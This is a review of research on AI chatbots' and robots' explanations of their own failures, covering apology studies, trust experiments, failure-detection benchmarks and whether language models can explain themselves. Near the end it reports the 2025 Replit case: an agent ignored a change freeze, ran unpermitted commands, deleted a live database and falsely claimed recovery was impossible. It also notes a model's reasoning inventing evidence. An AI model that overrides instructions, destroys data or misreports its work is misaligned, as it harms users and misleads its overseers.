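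For each mistake, participants chose between apologies presented in pairs. A rote apology contained only "I'm sorry" and the correction. An empathic one added how the mistake might have affected Alice, and an explanatory one added what caused the mistake. Every version included an apology, so the experiment shows what an explanation adds to an apology, not whether an explanation could replace one.

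Participants preferred explanatory apologies overall, followed by empathic and then rote ones, but the order varied with the mistake. For the booking, they clearly preferred the explanatory apology. For the career advice, they preferred the empathic one, and the explanatory apology did no better than the rote one. Some participants read the chatbot's reference to biases in its training data as an attempt to justify sexism or shift the blame. For the invented paper, none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

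The explanations also differed in how useful they were to Alice. For the booking, the chatbot admitted that it "didn't account for the time zone difference", so Alice would know to check the time whenever she books from another zone. This was the most useful of the three explanations and also the clearest favourite, which suggests that people do not dislike explanations for being informative. For the invented paper, the chatbot explained that it produces answers from patterns in its training data without checking them. This gives Alice a good reason to look up every reference, but it does not help her tell real references from invented ones.

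Participants' reasons fit the excuse view better than the informing view. About half of the comments in favour of explanatory apologies expressed appreciation for the explanation, and only about 7 per cent mentioned learning something that would improve future use. Among people who rejected an explanatory apology, 12 per cent complained of excuses or shifted blame and 19 per cent of unnecessary information. But people who cared more about understanding, predicting and controlling chatbots were more likely to choose the explanatory version. Some of them may have wanted the explanation because it was useful, even if they did not say so.

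These are preferences about wording, not measurements of trust. The correction was right in every case, and Alice always thanked the chatbot for it. When participants rated the mistakes themselves, they were more willing to trust a chatbot's next answer after the booking error than after the invented paper or the biased advice. In about 15 per cent of the comments on the invented paper, participants mentioned changing how they would use the chatbot. Reading about the mistake may have taught some people to be careful, whatever the apology contained.

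In *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, Chen, Luo and Yin (2025) measured trust among 512 people who imagined consulting an AI doctor about fish oil and getting advice that contradicted what they already knew. The AI doctor then blamed either itself, for retrieving inaccurate information, or the user, for providing too little information. It also offered either detailed dosage advice with links or warm reassurance.

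Trust recovered more when the system blamed itself. It also recovered more after reassurance than after detailed advice, although Chen and colleagues had predicted the opposite. Detailed advice worked better when the system had blamed itself, and reassurance worked better when it had blamed the user.

The detailed advice was about fish oil, so it could not help anyone judge when the AI doctor would be wrong. Blaming the user was potentially more helpful. If the advice really went wrong because the user had left something out, users could expect better answers when they described their situation more fully, and would have reason to be wary of answers to short questions. Users cannot see or influence the cause given in "I retrieved inaccurate information", yet that explanation won back more trust than blaming the user did, perhaps because people resented the blame or did not believe it. They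 had some reason to doubt it, since a system designed to look competent would blame the user whether or not the user was at fault.

Trust can also depend on how a system speaks, even when it explains nothing. In *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* (Mou, Ye and Ma, 2026), 132 students invested virtual coins in digital art on the advice of a chatbot called Tobi, whose lines a research assistant delivered from a nearby room. Tobi spoke to some students as an equal and a friend, and to others as a servant who called them "master". The researchers arranged for losses in the fourth and sixth of seven rounds.

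Students entrusted more coins to the friendly Tobi, and their investments were steadier after the losses. The coins measure what people did, so they are better evidence of reliance than a questionnaire. But both versions lost in the same two rounds, so the friendly one's performance did not justify the extra coins.

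## Whether users learn the failure conditions

Students gave a friendly chatbot more coins, but they could not have predicted from its manner which investment would fail next. An explanation might help people predict failures better. To test this, researchers have to compare how often people follow the system when it is right and when it is wrong. Few experiments report both rates, though some report enough data to calculate them.

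### What people work out for themselves

An explanation can only teach people what they have not already seen, so it helps to know what they conclude from an unexplained failure. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 326 people videos of a robot arm whose task was to put a plastic water bottle in a bin. Before each video, participants bet two dollars of their pay on either the robot or a coin toss, and rated their confidence in the bet from 1 to 5. That rating, made negative for bets on the coin, gives a score between −5 and 5 for how reliable they thought the robot was.

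The failures followed a classification of human error. For a slip, where the plan is right but the movement goes wrong, the robot pushed the bottle with a closed gripper. For a lapse, where the plan is lost partway through, it reached for the bottle and froze for 15 seconds. For a mistake, where the plan itself is wrong, it smoothly put a reusable thermos or a stapler in the bin, or a marker pen in a mug.

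The average score fell by 3.4 points after the slip and 2.5 after the lapse. After the mistakes, it fell by 1.7 for the marker and 0.7 for the stapler, and rose by 0.2 for the thermos. The statistical evidence that the kinds of failure differed was weak. The thermos result is simple to explain, because 42 per cent of those who saw the robot throw away the thermos said the robot had done its job, although the bottle was still on the table.

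Some people also saw physical trouble where there was none. Violette and colleagues asked participants whether the robot had had difficulty moving the bottle, and 29 per cent gave an answer that did not match the video. Most of these participants had taken a lapse or a mistake for a slip. Someone who thinks the robot's grip is weak will watch it when it lifts heavy things, which doesn't help if it actually confuses one drinks container with another.

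After two more videos in which the robot succeeded, 95 per cent of all participants bet on it with a confidence of at least 3. This fits the performance view, but both successes were on the same table with the same objects, so they gave little evidence of how the robot would do elsewhere.

A robot's body language does not replace an explanation of why it failed. In *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020), 372 people watched a robot fail to hand over a cup, without knowing that the cup was slightly out of its reach. In some versions, the robot shook its head or moved its arm in a way meant to hint at the cause. Participants found these cues confusing without an explanation, and they wanted an explanation whichever version they saw.

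So users have something to learn from an explanation. In the thermos case, a good explanation would also lower the trust of everyone who had not noticed the failure.

### A scout robot with a faulty camera

The strongest evidence that explanations can teach people when to doubt a robot comes from an experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which some participants worked with a faulty robot that reported its confidence or its sensor readings. Participants searched a simulated foreign town with a robot scout, in three missions of eight buildings each. The robot scanned each building for chemical weapons, gunmen and hostile conversation, and declared it safe or dangerous. The participant then went in with or without protective gear, which took about 30 seconds to put on and another 30 to take off. Participants who met danger without the gear died in the simulation, and the team had to search the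 whole town again.

One version of the robot was always right. The other was wrong about one time in six because its camera missed gunmen, so it sometimes declared a dangerous building safe but never declared a safe building dangerous. Some participants heard only the robot's verdict, while others also heard a confidence figure, such as "I am 78% confident about this assessment", or a list of what the chemical sensor, camera and microphone had detected.

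The sensor readings and the confidence figure both helped because they reflected conflicts between sensors, such as when the camera detected nobody but the microphone picked up hostile talk. Participants who heard the readings could notice the conflict themselves. The confidence figure fell in these cases because the robot calculated it from all its readings together.

The additions made no significant difference on any measure when the robot was flawless, but they made a large difference when it was faulty. *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016), a second paper on the same experiment, adds a group who heard readings from two sensors but not from the microphone. The robot's messages came from a POMDP, a mathematical model for choosing actions when some of the facts are uncertain. The table gives the results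 for the faulty robot.

| What the robot added to its verdict | Trust (1 to 7) | Missions succeeded | Correct decisions | Followed the robot when it was right (estimate) | Followed it when it was wrong (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.31 | 52% | 71.9% | 78% | 57% |
| Two sensor readings | 4.28 | 43% | 74.0% | 81% | 59% |
| Three sensor readings | 6.07 | 94% | 87.0% | 91% | 34% |
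| A confidence figure | 6.15 | 97% | 91.9% | 96% | 28% |

The papers do not report the last two columns, but one can estimate them from how often people followed the robot overall and how often they decided correctly. When the robot is right, following it adds to both totals and overriding it adds to neither. When the robot is wrong, following it adds only to the first total and overriding it adds only to the second. The sum of the two totals therefore includes two for each correct verdict that people followed and one for each wrong verdict.

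People who heard the confidence figure followed the robot 84.6 per cent of the time and decided correctly 91.9 per cent of the time. The robot was wrong 16.7 per cent of the time. People therefore followed a right verdict in (84.6 + 91.9 − 16.7) / 2 = 79.9 per cent of decisions and a wrong one in 4.7 per cent. This means they followed 96 per cent of the robot's right verdicts and 28 per cent of its wrong ones.

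These figures are rough, because people who died and started again saw some buildings more than once, and the robot's error rate may have varied between groups. But they show the pattern expected of a diagnostic explanation rather than an excuse. Compared with people who heard only the verdict, people who heard three readings or a confidence figure followed the robot more when it was right and much less when it was wrong. They followed it somewhat more often overall, but that difference was not significant.

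Participants who heard only the robot's verdict did worse than if they had always followed it, which would have been right about 83 per cent of the time. They noticed that it made errors but could not tell which verdicts were wrong, and they overrode about a fifth of the correct ones. Some of this may have been caution, since wearing protective gear in a safe building counted as a wrong decision but took only a minute. Even so, only about half of their missions succeeded.

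The group with two sensor readings heard plenty of detail, and after a few deaths could have worked out that the camera was at fault. But the broken camera detected no gunmen whether or not there were any, so without the microphone, which could pick up the gunmen's talk, they still could not tell which buildings were dangerous. The only safe policy was to wear gear every time. Their trust and their decisions were no better than those of people who heard only the verdict.

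Two features of the experiment probably make the explanations look more effective than they were. Wang and colleagues recruited the last two groups in the table after seeing the results for the first two, so participants were not randomly assigned to receive the useful messages. They also assigned 25 people to each of these later groups but could analyse only 19 and 18 with the faulty robot, because the others left the simulation or skipped questions. All the incomplete entries came from people who received explanations. If the less careful participants dropped out, those who remained would have done better anyway. This is unlikely to explain all of the rise in successful missions from 52 to 97 per cent, but it may explain some.

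### Whether the higher trust was deserved

People who received a useful explanation rated the faulty robot's ability at about 6.1 out of 7, though it was wrong one time in six. People with the flawless robot and no explanation rated its ability at 6.39. These similar ratings look like the overtrust that the 2003 camouflage study found.

Wang and colleagues argue that the higher rating is justified because a robot is more useful when it helps people judge its advice. Their results support this. People working with the faulty robot made 91.9 per cent of their decisions correctly when it gave a confidence figure, close to the 93.4 per cent for people whose flawless robot gave no explanation. The two-sensor group's longer messages did not change trust, which is evidence against the idea that any explanation increases trust by sounding like a reason.

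As a rating of how well the robot detects danger, though, 6.15 is too high, because the camera was just as bad for the people who gave the robot 4.31. The questionnaire asked about ability, and participants may have taken that to include giving useful warnings. The difference would matter if someone used the robot where its messages no longer helped. If the microphone failed too, neither sensor would detect the danger, and the robot would wrongly report with confidence that all was well. Someone who trusted the robot because its warnings had been good would then be in more danger than someone who had never trusted it.

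People's trust may not have depended on usefulness alone. Across all participants, trust correlated more closely with how well they felt they understood the robot's decisions (0.71) than with how many decisions they got right (0.51). People who heard confidence figures felt they understood the robot much better than those who heard only its verdict, although a percentage does not explain how the robot reached that verdict.

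### Deciding well without knowing the cause

Wang and colleagues had measured understanding only by asking people whether they understood. Their next experiment, reported in *Is It My Looks?* (Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, 2018), included a test. In it, 61 students at an American military college completed eight missions of 15 buildings each, and they believed they had a new robot for each mission. Every robot was right about 12 buildings and wrong about three. Half of the robots gave a confidence figure with each verdict, and the other half gave only the verdict. After each mission, the students had to name the part of the robot that needed repair.

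| | Verdict only | Verdict and confidence figure |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's ability (1 to 7) | 2.99 | 5.07 |
| Felt they understood its decisions (1 to 7) | 2.75 | 3.65 |
| Named the faulty part (0 to 1) | 0.414 | 0.275 |
| Followed the robot | 89.3% | 78.9% |
| Correct decisions | 69% | 85.1% |

All of these differences were statistically significant. With the confidence figure, the students made better decisions and felt they understood more, but were less able to name the faulty part.

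With the figure, the students decided correctly 85.1 per cent of the time, more than the 80 per cent they would have reached by always obeying the robot. This is better evidence of calibration than the fall in following from 89.3 to 78.9 per cent, which Wang and colleagues treat as a sign of it. That fall brought the rate of following close to the robots' 80 per cent accuracy, but someone who followed the robot on a random 80 per cent of buildings would decide correctly only 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The same calculation as before suggests that the students followed about 35 per cent of the robot's wrong verdicts when they had the figure. Without it, they must have followed nearly all of them, although the method is approximate and gives an impossible estimate of just over 100 per cent.

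Trust and reliance also moved in opposite directions. The students rated their trust in the silent robots at only 3 out of 7 but followed their recommendations nine times out of ten. They may have had little choice. Putting on and taking off the gear took 40 seconds per building, so wearing it in all 15 would have used up the whole ten-minute mission. A student who distrusted the robot but could not tell which of its verdicts were right had no better option than to follow it.

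Users can decide well without knowing why a robot fails, because they can rely on its confidence figure. People can take an umbrella when the forecast gives an 80 per cent chance of rain without knowing anything about weather fronts. Similarly, students who put on the gear whenever the figure was low did not need to ask why it was low, and Wang and colleagues suggest that many did not ask. Students without the figure had only their experience of the robot's errors to go on, so they had some reason to try to work out what was wrong with it. Trying to do so did not lead to better decisions, perhaps because it is hard to turn a suspicion about a sensor into a judgement about a particular building.

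The students with the figure relied on the robot's own estimate of its error boundary and had not learned where the boundary lay. That is enough while the robot keeps giving the figure and it stays accurate, but not for someone who has to repair the robot or who next works with a robot that has the same camera and gives no figures. The test may understate the difference in knowledge, because the same parts were faulty in every mission. A student who found the fault while working with a silent robot could therefore give the same answer about the next one.

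After each wrong verdict, half the robots also admitted the error and promised to update their algorithms back at base. This had no significant overall effect on trust, understanding or decisions. It may have raised trust slightly, from 2.86 to 3.13, when the robot gave no confidence figure, but there was no sign of an increase when the robot gave one. Wang and colleagues point out that the students never worked with the same robot again and so never saw the promise kept.

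### Explaining a failure and testing the next one

In all of Wang and colleagues' experiments, the useful explanation came with each recommendation, before the participant acted on it, and none of the robots explained a failure afterwards. Unlike an explanation after a failure, a confidence figure is about the case at hand, so users do not have to remember or recognise anything. The results show that people will use information about when to doubt a robot, but not that hearing "I missed the gunmen because my camera is faulty" would make anyone safer in the next building. The two-sensor group's results suggest that it might not.

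Researchers could directly test whether users learn the failure conditions by explaining a failure after it happens, then asking people to predict the next one or observing whether they guard against it. Published tests of this kind are hard to find, and none of the trust repair experiments described so far did this, but two studies come fairly close.

In *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Khanna, Yadollahi et al., 2023), 55 people who had never worked with a robot helped one stock a shelf. Over four rounds, each person set out 16 household objects on a table, and the robot tried to move them to the shelf. It failed with nine of them because they did not fit its gripper, were too heavy, or belonged on a low shelf that its arm could not reach.

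After each failure, the robot asked for help with a short, medium or full message. The short message named the action the robot could not perform, as in "I can't place the object", and asked the person to do it. The medium message added the cause. The full message also included what the robot had managed to do and a more exact description of the help it needed. Some people heard the same kind of message throughout, while others heard the full message in the first round and shorter ones after that.

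The low shelf caused the most trouble. In the first round, 18 per cent of people who heard the short message put the object in the right place, compared with 61 per cent of those who heard the full one. Khanna and colleagues think many of the others understood that the robot needed help but did not realise the low shelf was the problem, and used the upper one.

In both the third and fourth rounds, people who had only ever heard the short message succeeded with the low shelf 18 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for people who still heard the full message. Those who had heard the full message only in the first round succeeded 36 per cent of the time in one of these rounds and 64 per cent in the other. Some people may therefore have remembered what they learned from a single full explanation. But each group had only 11 people, and those who had heard the full message earlier did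 not do significantly better in the third round than those who never had. Another group was told less in each round until the robot only shook its head, and at that point they did worse.

Naming the cause did not always help either. With heavy objects in the first round, 55 per cent of people succeeded after the medium message, which mentioned the weight, compared with 82 per cent after the short one and 97 per cent after the full one. The medium message asked people to "carry the object" but didn't say where to put it, so they may have focused on the weight and missed the instruction. Only 11 people heard each of the two shorter messages, so the gap between those two could also be due to chance.

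In *User Study Exploring the Role of Explanation of Failures by Robots*, Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2023) measured whether people could fix a failure after the robot announced it, but did not ask whether they had expected it. They could easily have asked, and the answers would have been a good test of learning. The robot failed with the same pen box in three of the four rounds, always because the box belonged on the low shelf. The researchers wanted the failures not to be obvious from looking at the objects, so anyone who predicted the pen box failure in the third round would probably have learned it from the first.

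The second study, *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues, 2026), does ask participants for predictions. It used robots that run on foundation models, general-purpose models that let one robot attempt many different tasks on request. Participants saw real records of 16 household tasks, such as moving a bottle of tea to the refrigerator door, and rated their confidence that each attempt would succeed before watching it. They had up to four kinds of information: the robot's estimated success rate on the task, its most likely way of failing, its success rate on a similar task, and how it had failed at that similar task.

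For example, one description of a past failure was that the robot had grasped the can and then halted. Each kind of information made participants feel better able to judge the robot, and most later called failure descriptions useful. But among the 101 people in the analysis, only the estimated success rate improved predictions. With it, participants predicted correctly 61.9 per cent of the time.

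Even that is a poor score, because the robots succeeded in about 66 per cent of attempts, so somebody who predicted success every time would have done slightly better. Part of the shortfall arises because Sheidlower and colleagues counted a neutral answer as a prediction of failure. The participants were also somewhat overconfident. When they were surest of success, the estimated success rate averaged only about 76 per cent.

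The failure descriptions could hardly have helped much with this task. They described how the robot had failed but deliberately left out why, so they gave people no way to tell a good attempt from a bad one. They can instead help people prepare for a failure. In an example from Sheidlower and colleagues, a person who knows that a robot tends to drop things can stand ready to catch a vase it is putting away. Knowing this does not make the person better at predicting whether the vase will fall. Unlike a good excuse, the descriptions did not make people more comfortable with the robot.

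### What helps people diagnose a failure

The content of an explanation after a failure affects what users can learn from it. In Lee, Praveena and Mutlu's *REX* (2024), short for repair and explanation, 162 people read stories about a household robot that could not do what its owner asked. In one story, the owner tells the robot to put the groceries on the kitchen counter, but someone else is painting the counter and has told the robot to keep things off it. The robot either does nothing or works around the problem, in this case by using the table.

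When the robot found a way around a conflict, it gave one of three explanations. It named only the type of conflict (for example, that the request clashed with an existing rule), gave its reasoning about the conflict, or gave its reasoning about both the conflict and its solution. Participants found the explanation helpful in 58 per cent of responses to the first kind, 83 per cent to the second and 93 per cent to the third. Trust and satisfaction were also higher when the robot gave its reasoning than when it named only the type of conflict. One participant complained of the first kind, "my request conflicted with existing rules, but what rules?"

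About a quarter of responses to the two fuller explanations mentioned learning what the robot could do, or how to word requests in future. "Now I can tell which tasks are suitable," one participant wrote. The informing view predicts this, but the learning was self-reported. Lee and colleagues did not test whether participants could predict if the robot would manage a new request. The students with the confidence figure also felt that they understood their robot better, but they did worse when tested.

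In some of the stories, the fuller explanations gave people good reason to trust the robot less. A robot that could not walk the dogs opened the back door and let them out, and 65 per cent of participants thought this inappropriate. Someone who reads this learns something useful about the robot, that it will leave a door open to get a job done. Another robot cleaned the kitchen counter because it knew the owner's routine, and people wondered how it had learned this. In a follow-up with a physical robot, seven of the eight people who faced a risk to safety called it severe, and most of the eight wanted the robot to stop rather than improvise.

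Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, tested people's knowledge rather than relying on their opinions. They showed 70 people simulated scenes in which a robot got stuck while trying to carry things from a dining table to a kitchen counter. For each failure, participants had to pick the cause, such as an object hidden behind another, and the remedy. They did this for six failures without explanations and then for 12 more with explanations, except for one group that never received any.

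Some explanations gave only the failed action, as in "Robot could not find the object." Some added context, such as "because the object is hidden from view", and others added history, meaning the last thing the robot had done successfully. People identified the cause better with context than with the action alone or no explanation. Context also helped them identify remedies significantly better than no explanation did, but not significantly better than the action alone. History improved both measures compared with no explanation. Combining context and history helped most, especially with faults inside the robot, which people could not see in the scene.

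The test design partly explains the advantage of context, since someone who has just read that the object is hidden from view can easily choose "hidden object" from a list of causes. Context helped less with finding the remedy, which takes another step. Still, the result shows that people need to be told the cause because they usually cannot infer it from the failed action. This fits the finding that many people misread failures in Violette and colleagues' videos.

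Once the explanations began, the experiment also tested people only on the failure that the robot had just explained. Das and colleagues put the six unexplained failures first, to measure what people already knew. Six more unexplained failures at the end would have tested whether the 12 explained ones had taught people to recognise the causes themselves. Even that would have tested diagnosis rather than prediction, because the robot would already have stopped.

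In this experiment, the researchers knew the cause of each simulated failure and wrote the robot's explanations themselves. Das and colleagues then trained a neural network to produce messages with context and history from data about the robot's state. In an office that was not part of the training data, its messages were right in about 82 per cent of cases on average. In a second study with 41 people, the best version helped participants as much as the handwritten messages did. It most often confused an object too far away to grasp with an object too close to others. A user who believed the wrong explanation would push the object nearer when the robot needed the objects around it cleared away.

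## Whether a system can give a true account of its own failure

Explanations can teach people when a system will fail only if they are true. A false one might lead someone to push an object closer to a robot that needed more space. How likely an explanation is to be true depends on where it comes from. Some systems keep a record of their own workings, such as sensor readings, logs or an explicit decision model, and a program can read the cause from that record. A separate diagnostic program can also infer the cause, usually from video. If the system is a language model, users can ask it why it erred.

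### Reading a cause off a decision model

Wang and colleagues generated the scout robot's messages from the same POMDP that chose its actions. The model lists the facts that might be true of a building, the declarations the robot can make and their likely effects. It also includes the readings each sensor can give, how often each sensor is wrong, and a reward for each outcome.

1. The robot scans the building and records what each sensor detects.
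2. It combines the readings with the sensors' error rates to calculate the probability that the building is dangerous.
3. For each declaration it could make ("safe" or "dangerous"), it estimates the chance that its teammate will come to harm and the time the search will take.
4. It weighs these outcomes by their rewards and picks the better declaration.
5. A program puts values from these steps into ready-made sentences.

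Different parts of the model produce different sentences. The probability becomes "I am 67% confident about this assessment." The estimated outcomes become a warning about the chance of injury without protective gear. The sensor error rates become "My image processing will fail to detect armed gunmen 30% of the time."

These explanations are faithful by design because they use the same numbers that produced the decision. In the scout experiments, people heard confidence figures or sensor readings. The sentence about error rates would come closer to stating a failure condition, because it implies that a camera report of no gunmen is only weak evidence that none are present.

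A faithful explanation can still mislead people if the robot's model of itself is wrong. Suppose one building in five contains gunmen, and the robot's model assumes that its camera misses them 30 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the camera detects nobody, the robot calculates the chance of gunmen as (0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8), or 7 per cent, and reports that it is 93 per cent confident the building is safe. If the camera has in fact broken and never detects gunmen, its result provides no evidence, and the chance that the building is safe is still 80 per cent. The robot has accurately described how it reached its verdict, but the chance that its teammate will encounter gunmen is nearly three times what it calculated.

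Wang and colleagues note that they can make a simulated robot less able by letting it overestimate or underestimate the accuracy of its sensors. Engineers can only put an error rate into the robot's model if they know it, so explanations drawn from the model will be least reliable for failures that nobody foresaw. Many newer robots have no such model. They run on neural networks that turn images and instructions directly into movements, with no explicit list of beliefs and rewards.

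### What sensor logs can settle

A robot without a decision model can still log its sensor readings. In *Which Hand Was Late*, Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026) tested how much such logs reveal about the cause of a failure. Two simulated robot arms had to open a locked door. One turned a key-like tool and held it, because it sprang back when released, while the other pushed the door. The door opened only if the push was strong enough while the key was turned. The force needed varied between attempts and was hidden from the robot.

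The researchers introduced faults into 758 attempts and read the true cause of each failure from the simulator's record of the lock. In some failures, an arm made the wrong movement. In others, the arms moved correctly but at different times, the push was too weak, or both problems occurred.

They then trained the same simple classifier on one kind of sensor data at a time. They scored it by AUC, the chance that it ranks a failure of one kind above a failure of another, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifier could not distinguish a delay in the hand holding the tool from a weak push using the force sensor on the pushing hand (AUC 0.40), because the pushing hand met the same resistance in both cases. A robot that relied on this sensor would explain that it had pushed too weakly, and would push harder next time. The torque sensor on the tool hand scored 1.00, and the positions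 of both arms together scored at least 0.97 whichever hand was late.

So an accurate sensor in the wrong place can lead to a false explanation. These scores also depended on the arms following a fixed schedule. When the arms started at random times, the same position data no longer showed which hand was late, but the difference between the arms' starting times still did.

If a robot's push on a door never coincided with a turned key, nothing in the log shows whether the push was strong enough to open the door. Bonin and colleagues calculated in advance that when the tool hand was late, no passive sensor could do better than guessing whether the push was also too weak. In the experiment, none scored above 0.554. An honest robot would have to report that one hand was late and that it couldn't tell whether it had also pushed hard enough.

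That admission was useful. In 386 failures, the movements were right but the door stayed shut. A policy that named a single cause and corrected it repaired 211 of them within two attempts. Another policy checked only whether the hands had acted together and made the matching correction, then corrected both timing and force if that failed. It repaired 297, as many as a policy that knew the true cause. The policy that knew the cause still did better on the first attempt, repairing 289 failures against 200, which could matter a great deal where a second attempt is impossible or dangerous.

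The researchers knew the true causes because they could replay each attempt exactly and change one thing at a time. For the 119 failures with two causes, correcting the timing alone opened the door in only 3, lowering the required force alone never opened it, and changing both always did. Outside a simulator, few failures can be replayed this exactly, so a diagnosis is usually an inference.

### Inferring the cause from video

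Many recent diagnostic programs are vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. They have to detect that a robot failed before they can explain why. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such models on detection, the easier task, using 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources. About three quarters of the failures occurred naturally instead of being staged.

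The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 0.77. This measure averages the share of failures and the share of successes that a model correctly identifies, so guessing scores 0.5. The models did well when the outcome depended on which object had moved, and poorly when it depended on whether two things had made contact. On a set of assembly tasks that depended on contact, none scored above 0.60. Newer models than those tested may do better.

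A score of 0.77 can mean that most explanations concern failures that never happened. Suppose a robot fails in one attempt out of ten, and the program correctly identifies 77 per cent of failures and 77 per cent of successes. In 1,000 attempts, it will flag 77 real failures and mistake 207 successes for failures, so 73 per cent of the failures it explains will never have happened. The models in the test tended to classify unclear attempts as successes, which would produce fewer false alarms but leave more real failures unexplained.

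Special training helped less than published scores suggest. All five detectors built for robot failures scored below the general-purpose models they started from, though two of them only marginally. One of the five, the *RoboFAC* (2025) model, had a published accuracy of 80.6 per cent, but 79.7 per cent of the attempts in that test were failures, so a program that always answered "failure" would have done almost as well. In a balanced sample, Navasardyan and colleagues found that the model labelled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures. Training on simulated failures also has limits, since *Guardian* (2025) found that models trained only on simulations transferred poorly to real robots.

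Some systems now write explanations as well. In *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model called ARMOR takes a video as input and produces a verdict and an explanation. It then revises both over several rounds, using its previous output as input each time. It repeats this whole process several times and keeps the version in which it is most confident. The table gives the share of correct verdicts and a language model's score, from 0 to 1, for how closely each explanation matches a reference explanation in meaning.

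| Test | Footage | Correct verdicts | Explanation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLBench | Simulated | 91.7% | 0.72 |
| ManiSkill | Simulated | 99.0% | 0.67 |
| Sparrow | Real warehouse | 73.3% | 0.50 |
| ARMBench | Real warehouse | 72.5% | 0.70 |

In the simulated tests, the researchers introduced the faults themselves, so the reference explanations were true. For the warehouse footage, human annotators wrote the reference explanations after the fact. A high score on that footage shows that the model's explanations match the annotators' accounts, but Violette and colleagues found that people often misread robot failures. The warehouse scores are therefore weaker evidence than the simulation scores that the model's explanations are true.

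Qi and colleagues also observed that revision usually changed the explanation to fit the verdict. This generally helped because the verdicts were more reliable than the explanations. On RLBench, the explanation score rose from 0.48 before revision to 0.72 after three rounds. But if the verdict is wrong, revision could produce a coherent account of a failure that did not occur.

An explanation can also contain invented evidence. Navasardyan and colleagues read the reasoning that the model Gemma 4 wrote before its verdicts. In one video, the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl, and the bowl stays empty. The model's reasoning included a step to verify the result, but that step described the apple as clearly visible in the bowl. The reasoning averaged 1,868 characters for wrong answers and 1,464 for right ones, so someone who took longer reasoning as a sign of care would have trusted the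 wrong answers more.

Better evidence helps these programs more than extra time to reason. Cropping each video to the area that decided the outcome raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 0.773 to 0.797, though contact remained difficult to judge. Das and colleagues trained a fairly accurate diagnostic network that used data about the robot's own state, which a camera cannot record.

Another design uses a language model to suggest causes and the robot's records to test them. *WSM-Aware HRI* proposes a system in which the language model lists the assumptions behind a user's instruction and the evidence that would confirm each one. The system then checks them against the robot's sensors and connected devices before the robot acts. For example, someone who asks a robot to put out a fire with water is assuming that the fire is not electrical. The language model can suggest a wrong assumption without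 much harm, because the system checks it. The system identified the mismatches correctly in a test of ten cases, which is too few to estimate how often it would fail.

### An agent that explained its own mistake

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was using an AI agent made by Replit to build software from plain-language requests. He had ordered a freeze on changes, but the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. When he questioned it, the agent wrote, "I destroyed months of work in seconds." It also wrote that it had run commands without permission and had panicked when database queries came back empty (Fortune, 2025).

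The agent also told Lemkin that he could not recover the data with a rollback because it had destroyed every version of the database, according to a 19 July post by Lemkin reported in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). He tried a rollback anyway, and it worked. Replit's introductory documentation, which The Stack quotes, stated that a rollback also reverses changes to the database.

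Anyone with the logs could confirm the agent's statements that it had deleted the data and disobeyed instructions. Its claim that the data could not be recovered was also easy to check, but it was false and nearly stopped Lemkin from trying to recover the data. The agent's claim that it panicked is the only part of its account that explains the failure, and the reports of the case contain nothing that would confirm or refute it.

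SaaStr, the business community that Lemkin founded, called the claim about recovery a lie, putting the word in quotation marks. But SaaStr also reported that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. This would be enough to explain the false claim without any intent to deceive. The agent gave a confident answer instead of stating that it lacked this information. Replit responded by giving the agent access to the documentation, which should help it answer questions about recovery but not questions about why it did something.

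Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim. His mistake resembled that of the New York lawyers who, in 2023, submitted a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT whether they were real.

### The argument that language models cannot explain themselves

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, uses the lawyers' story to support a general argument. It runs roughly as follows.

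1. A language model produces an output, and a user asks it to explain that output.
2. To answer, the model runs again and predicts words that suit the request.
3. A true account of the mechanism would have to draw on what produced the output, such as the model's parameters, its training data or its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text.
4. If the model has no access to that information while it writes the explanation, the explanation cannot reflect it.

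Sarkar calls the explanations chatbots give of their own answers "exoplanations", because they come from outside the process they seem to describe. He recommends that chatbots introduce them with a disclaimer and offer arguments for and against an answer instead of claiming to explain how they reached it.

The argument depends on the condition in the fourth step. Most language models compute each new word partly from the activations of all the earlier words in the conversation, including the words of the output they are now explaining, so some information about how that output arose is still available. But ordinary training does not check a model's descriptions of its activations against the actual activations, so we have little reason to expect the descriptions to be accurate.

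An explanation can also be true without any such access. An engineer reading the log of Lemkin's session could find that the deletion followed some empty queries, and so could a language model with the log in its context. The model would be a diagnostic program applied to its own record, with no special authority but some chance of being right. Sarkar accepts that exoplanations may be correct, but argues that people give them more credit than they deserve because they assume the system knows what it did.

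Sarkar also cites studies from before 2024 in which models failed to explain their outputs accurately or systematically misrepresented the reasons for them. He mentions one exception, in which models identified the parts of the input that influenced them about as well as LIME, a standard method that estimates this without examining the model's internals.

### What a model's activations contain and what it writes

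Later research suggests that models often have information about their errors but leave it out of what they write. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) summarises work by Yuan and colleagues, who found that a simple statistical model trained on a language model's activations could predict whether the language model's answer was correct. The confidence the language model stated in words gave almost no information about whether it was right. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* reports a similar problem with chatbots' stated confidence, but advises users to ask for it because a chatbot that states low confidence is probably giving a bad answer.

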